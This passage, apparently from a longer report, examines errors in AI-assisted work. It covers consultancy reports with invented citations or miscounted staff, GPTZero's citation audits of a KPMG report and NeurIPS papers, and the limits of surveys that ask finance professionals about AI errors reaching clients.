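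The number of errors found also depends on how many people are looking. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) counted three to four times as many fixes to Linux kernel code more than 180 days old in July to September 2026 as in the last quarter of 2025. Fixes by first-time contributors rose from 258 to 3,149, and the share of all fixes that declared help from AI rose from almost nothing to 30%. People probably wrote most of this code, and a six-month follow-up would have missed all of these faults. Fixes increased because many more people were able to find and fix faults, not because the old code had become worse. Agent-written code merged today may likewise show more faults than code merged in 2025 simply because more people are searching, so a fair comparison needs human code from the same period.

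## Errors in published reports and client work

Consultants' reports, unlike software projects, have no history that researchers can search for fixes. Their errors usually become public only when someone outside the firm checks a claim and publishes the result. This has happened repeatedly since 2025, mostly to large consultancies. The last column of the table below gives the time from publication to exposure.

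| Report | What was wrong | Who had accepted it | Who found it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's review of Australia's welfare penalty system (July 2025) | References to papers that don't exist, and an invented quotation from a court judgment | The employment department, which paid for it and published it | A welfare academic, who told a journalist | Under 12 weeks |
| Deloitte's health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador (May 2025) | Invented papers, some credited to real researchers | The provincial government | A local news outlet | About 6 months |
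| KPMG's report on AI and customer experience (October 2025) | Garbled references and false claims about named organisations | KPMG, which published it under its own name | A company that sells reference-checking software | 7½ months |
| At least four reports by PwC Middle East (2024 to 2026) | Invented references and claims | PwC, which published them under its own name | The same software company | At least 18 months for the oldest |
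| Deloitte's staffing review for Wellington City Council (November 2025) | Double-counted staff, old data and overstated pay | The council's management, provisionally | A council paper set out most of the errors | Up to 9 months |

### How the errors came out

The Australian report examined the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, names Chris Rudge as the researcher who alerted the media. Emails released by the department, DEWR, include the journalist's enquiry and a demand that Deloitte respond the same day. Department staff then did a "quick review" and found 59 potential errors, as Karp (2025) reported from documents released under freedom of information laws. They did this review only after someone had complained. A similar review before publication would probably have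 caught many of the errors.

Deloitte's revised report is dated 26 September 2025. A further corrected version replaced it in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026).

The government of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte almost $1.6 million for a 526-page plan. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes how The Independent, a local news outlet, found that some of the plan's cost-effectiveness analyses relied on made-up papers. One listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing, as an author. She said the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, later reported that Deloitte had helped the government draft its response to these findings.

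KPMG and PwC published their reports to promote their expertise, not for a client. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes PwC's as a way to win consulting work in the Middle East. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and checking references, exposed both firms' reports. It found KPMG's through an automated search for reports with false references, according to its article *Chasing the Hallucinations*. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London then told the Financial Times that KPMG's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading, according to *KPMG pulls report on AI usage due to apparent hallucinations* (2026).

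The most recent accusation is against Accenture. In November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* that one of the firm's papers contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

Wellington is the only one of these cases in which the main errors were in the arithmetic. Deloitte told the city's council that it had 330 more staff than it needed. Wong (2026) reports in *Mayor* that Deloitte had counted some current employees twice by confusing them with vacant roles, and had relied on three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group. According to a council paper, Deloitte had also costed every employee at a full-time salary, regardless of hours worked, and assumed that any role with "project" in its title was a duplicate. The paper said that Deloitte had overstated staffing costs by $21.5 million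 and that 284 was a more accurate number of excess staff, though this figure did not correct for any other doubtful assumptions.

Whether the council had accepted the report is debatable. Inside Government (2025) reports that the council's chief executive described the work as a diagnostic snapshot that it still had to test. On the report's release, the PSA, a public service union, also pointed to fine print saying that the assumptions needed validating, but that general caveat doesn't disclose the double counting.

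### Replies from the firms, and the evidence that AI was involved

| Case | The firm's reply | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | Apologised, repaid the final instalment of its fee and said that the corrections did not affect its findings | Established: the firm disclosed it |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | Stands by its recommendations and is correcting "a small number" of citations | Partly established: the firm says AI helped with some citations but did not write the report |
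| KPMG | Withdrew the report, began an investigation and said it expects staff to check AI content | Alleged |
| PwC | Said it has quality control processes that it expects all staff to follow | Alleged |
| Deloitte, Wellington | Stands by the report and says a person must sign off all analysis | Alleged |

Even in Australia, the link between AI and the errors is an inference. Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, but *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* contains no statement from the firm that the model caused the mistakes. Deloitte (2025) said in a letter of apology to the department that its staff had not followed its review and oversight processes. If so, the firm had an acceptance check but skipped it, which is a different failure from checking the report and missing the errors.

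GPTZero bases its case against KPMG on the pattern of mistakes, arguing that a person would not consistently paraphrase the titles of sources or list a source's subject as its author. Its AI detector also rated several of the report's case studies as likely machine-written. GPTZero's case is plausible, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) still lists the AI system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. For PwC, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* found no direct indication of how the errors had happened.

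The evidence that AI caused the errors is weakest in the Wellington case. The mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview that AI had written "large chunks" of the report, but didn't say which parts. Deloitte said only that it uses AI tools "where appropriate". People made mistakes such as counting staff twice before language models existed, so AI may not have caused these.

### Why invented references dominate

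Anyone can look up a reference online in a few minutes, and someone who sees her name on a paper she never wrote knows the reference is false without searching. Finding the double counting in Wellington was harder because it required comparing Deloitte's figures with the council's own records of jobs, hours and vacancies.

An outsider can find a figure suspicious without being able to show that it is wrong. The KPMG report says that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, citing KPMG's own research. GPTZero noticed that KPMG's annual survey of chief executives, published the same month, gave 71% for what looked like the same question, and that the previous year's figure was 64%. But the 55% could have come from another survey or a different group of respondents, and only KPMG has the data to check.

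Readers can't fully check Deloitte's assurance that its Australian findings were sound. According to a document released by the Department of Finance, the work included an in-depth review of the penalty system's code against legislation and policy. A reader can check whether a judgment contains a quotation attributed to it, but can't repeat the code review without access to the system. Errors in the review could therefore remain even after every reference had been corrected.

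The way people search adds to the imbalance. GPTZero looks for bad references because its product checks references, and this kind of search misses a report with perfect references and a wrong total. Because the exposed cases include only errors that outsiders can find, they don't show that invented references are the most common error in consultants' work.

Readers who simply used the KPMG report didn't expose its errors either. GPTZero lists three trade publications and a major Czech newspaper that covered the report, and found that chatbots were citing it too. Each repetition made the report's claims look better supported, although none of these outlets seems to have checked them.

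### A correct reference can support a false claim

GPTZero classified all 45 citations in the KPMG report. It judged five to be accurate and 16 to be "hallucinations", meaning that details such as the title, author or date were wrong in a way it considered typical of a language model. It was unsure about another 12, and 12 more were too vague to match to any source. For the 33 citations with a likely match, it also checked whether the source supported what the report said:

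| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Total (33) | 12 | 7 | 14 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, whereas six of the 16 "hallucinations" led to a source that did. There are too few citations to show whether accuracy and support are related, but these cases do show that checkers need to read a source, not just confirm that it exists. One of the accurate citations was to an article about UBS's use of Microsoft's AI. A program that only looked up titles would have passed it, but GPTZero found that the article didn't describe the kind of AI that KPMG said UBS was using, and UBS disputed the report's claims.

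Other sources had even less to do with the text. KPMG reported that a Japanese railway company was using AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions. The apparent source was a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. KPMG also reported that the Austrian electricity company Verbund was using AI agents to manage household appliances and the charging of electric cars. The matching press release says that Verbund's investment arm had put money into a Swedish start-up, whose product is for businesses and industry.

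The error rate in the KPMG count also depends heavily on the definition of an error. GPTZero judged 36% of the citations to be hallucinations. The rate rises to 62% if the vague citations also count as invented, and to 89% if every citation it didn't judge accurate counts as an error. KPMG's defenders could argue that most of the 89% were formatting mistakes. GPTZero anticipates this objection and partly accepts it, because most of the citations have a matching source, but says that many of the details are made up.

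### An audit of accepted conference papers

The consultancy cases don't show how common such errors are, because nobody knows how many other reports people checked and found sound, or never checked. GPTZero, however, checked more than 4,000 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and reported invented references in at least 53, or about 1%, according to Fortune (2026).

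GPTZero's program searched the web and academic databases for each cited paper. Peer reviewers had already approved the papers, so the 1% measures errors that remained after review, and only one kind of error. It is not an error rate for delegated work, because many of the authors may not have used AI. GPTZero said around half of the affected papers were probably AI-generated or involved heavy use of AI. That estimate depends on detecting AI-written text, which is less reliable than looking up a reference.

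False positives matter a great deal because invented references are rare. Suppose 4,000 papers have 40 references each, or 160,000 in total. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of sound references would raise about 1,600 false alarms, many times the number of affected papers that GPTZero reported. A count from such a program is credible only if people have checked the references it flagged.

GPTZero told Fortune that its tool was more than 99% accurate. In its KPMG investigation, GPTZero explained that the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but has a higher rate of false positives, because it flags anything it can't verify online. That 99% is the tool's sensitivity, as defined earlier. Correcting the 1% for the checker's mistakes also requires its specificity, which a single accuracy figure does not give.

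GPTZero also has a commercial interest in the result, and its KPMG investigation ends by inviting readers to try its tool. This is a reason to check the company's findings rather than dismiss them, and published references are easy to check. According to *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026), the Financial Times verified the KPMG findings. GPTZero says it used a stricter definition of "hallucination" for KPMG than it uses for academic papers, to be fair to the firm.

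The 1% figure should not be applied to consultants' reports. Academic references usually give authors, a full title and a place of publication, while KPMG's endnotes had no web addresses and often named no real author. More than a quarter of them could not be matched to a source, even by an expert. Anyone auditing consultants' reports would need to decide how to count such references and choose reports at random instead of starting with ones that already looked suspicious.

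The 1% also does not measure how many papers reached a wrong conclusion. An experiment may be sound even if the paper reporting it has an invented reference, and checking references would not reveal a coding error that could change a paper's main result.

### What professionals believe

Most client work is confidential, so outsiders can't audit it and rely mainly on surveys of the people who produce it. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey by Macabacus in which 62% of finance professionals said they believed an AI-generated error had reached "a client or internal decision-maker" in the past year, while 38% were confident that none had. Macabacus, which sells software for creating and checking financial models and presentations, surveyed its own 75,000 users. Its report also draws on conversations with hundreds of clients and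 potential customers.

The announcement, Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals* (2026), omits the wording of the question and the number of the 75,000 users who replied. Its headline also changes the meaning of the result, because it mentions only errors that reached "a client" and leaves out internal decision-makers. If an analyst sends a faulty model to her director and the director sends it back, an error has reached an internal decision-maker, but the firm's review has worked.

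Many of the people who said yes were guessing. Randall reports that 46% of the 62% chose an answer along the lines of "probably, but no one noticed". That is about 29% of all respondents, which leaves 33% who may have had a particular error in mind. The 46% could instead be a share of everyone surveyed, since a summary can easily lose that detail, and then only 16% would be left.

The people who guessed may well be right. In the same survey, 85% spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated material before it went to a client, and the experiments described earlier suggest that reviewers often miss a third or more of the errors. But a respondent who reasons this way is making a prediction about her work rather than reporting something she saw.

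In the survey, 43% of analysts and associates said that AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of vice presidents and directors. This may be because senior staff see more errors when they review other people's work, or because they are more sceptical of a tool they use less, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

*1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors* (O'Bannon, 2026), in the trade magazine CPA Practice Advisor, reports that one in four executives said AI errors in their financial reporting had reached external audiences. This is narrower than the Macabacus question because it excludes internal recipients and covers only financial reporting. Executives are also further from the work than analysts, and may hear only about errors that caused trouble. These differences in questions and respondents could explain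 the gap between 25% and 62%. The 25% figure deserves little weight without the survey's sponsor, the number of executives and the exact wording of the question.

### Why belief can't be turned into an error rate

Both surveys ask whether something happened at least once, and the answer depends heavily on how much work a person sends out. If each deliverable has the same independent chance r of containing an error, someone who sends n of them has a chance of

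1 − (1 − r)^n

of sending at least one with an error. Suppose, generously, that every respondent knows the truth and that all of them send out the same amount of AI-assisted work. The survey results would then imply these error rates:

| Deliverables per respondent per year | Error rate if 62% say yes | Error rate if 25% say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |

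The same 62% could therefore come from rates that differ by a factor of a hundred. The last row is realistic if people answer for their whole firm, which the phrase "has an error reached a client" would allow. Ten colleagues who remember the same faulty presentation would then count as ten yes answers.

Real respondents don't know whether an error got through, and they wrongly answer both yes and no. Those who are confident that none did can't know about errors nobody noticed. Others may say yes because they have read about Deloitte's errors. People also disagree about what counts as an error.

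A more useful survey would ask each person to look up the last 20 AI-assisted deliverables they sent to a client and count how many needed a correction afterwards. This would provide a denominator, and people could check their email instead of relying on a general impression. The result would still be a complaint rate, which leaves out the residual errors that nobody reported.
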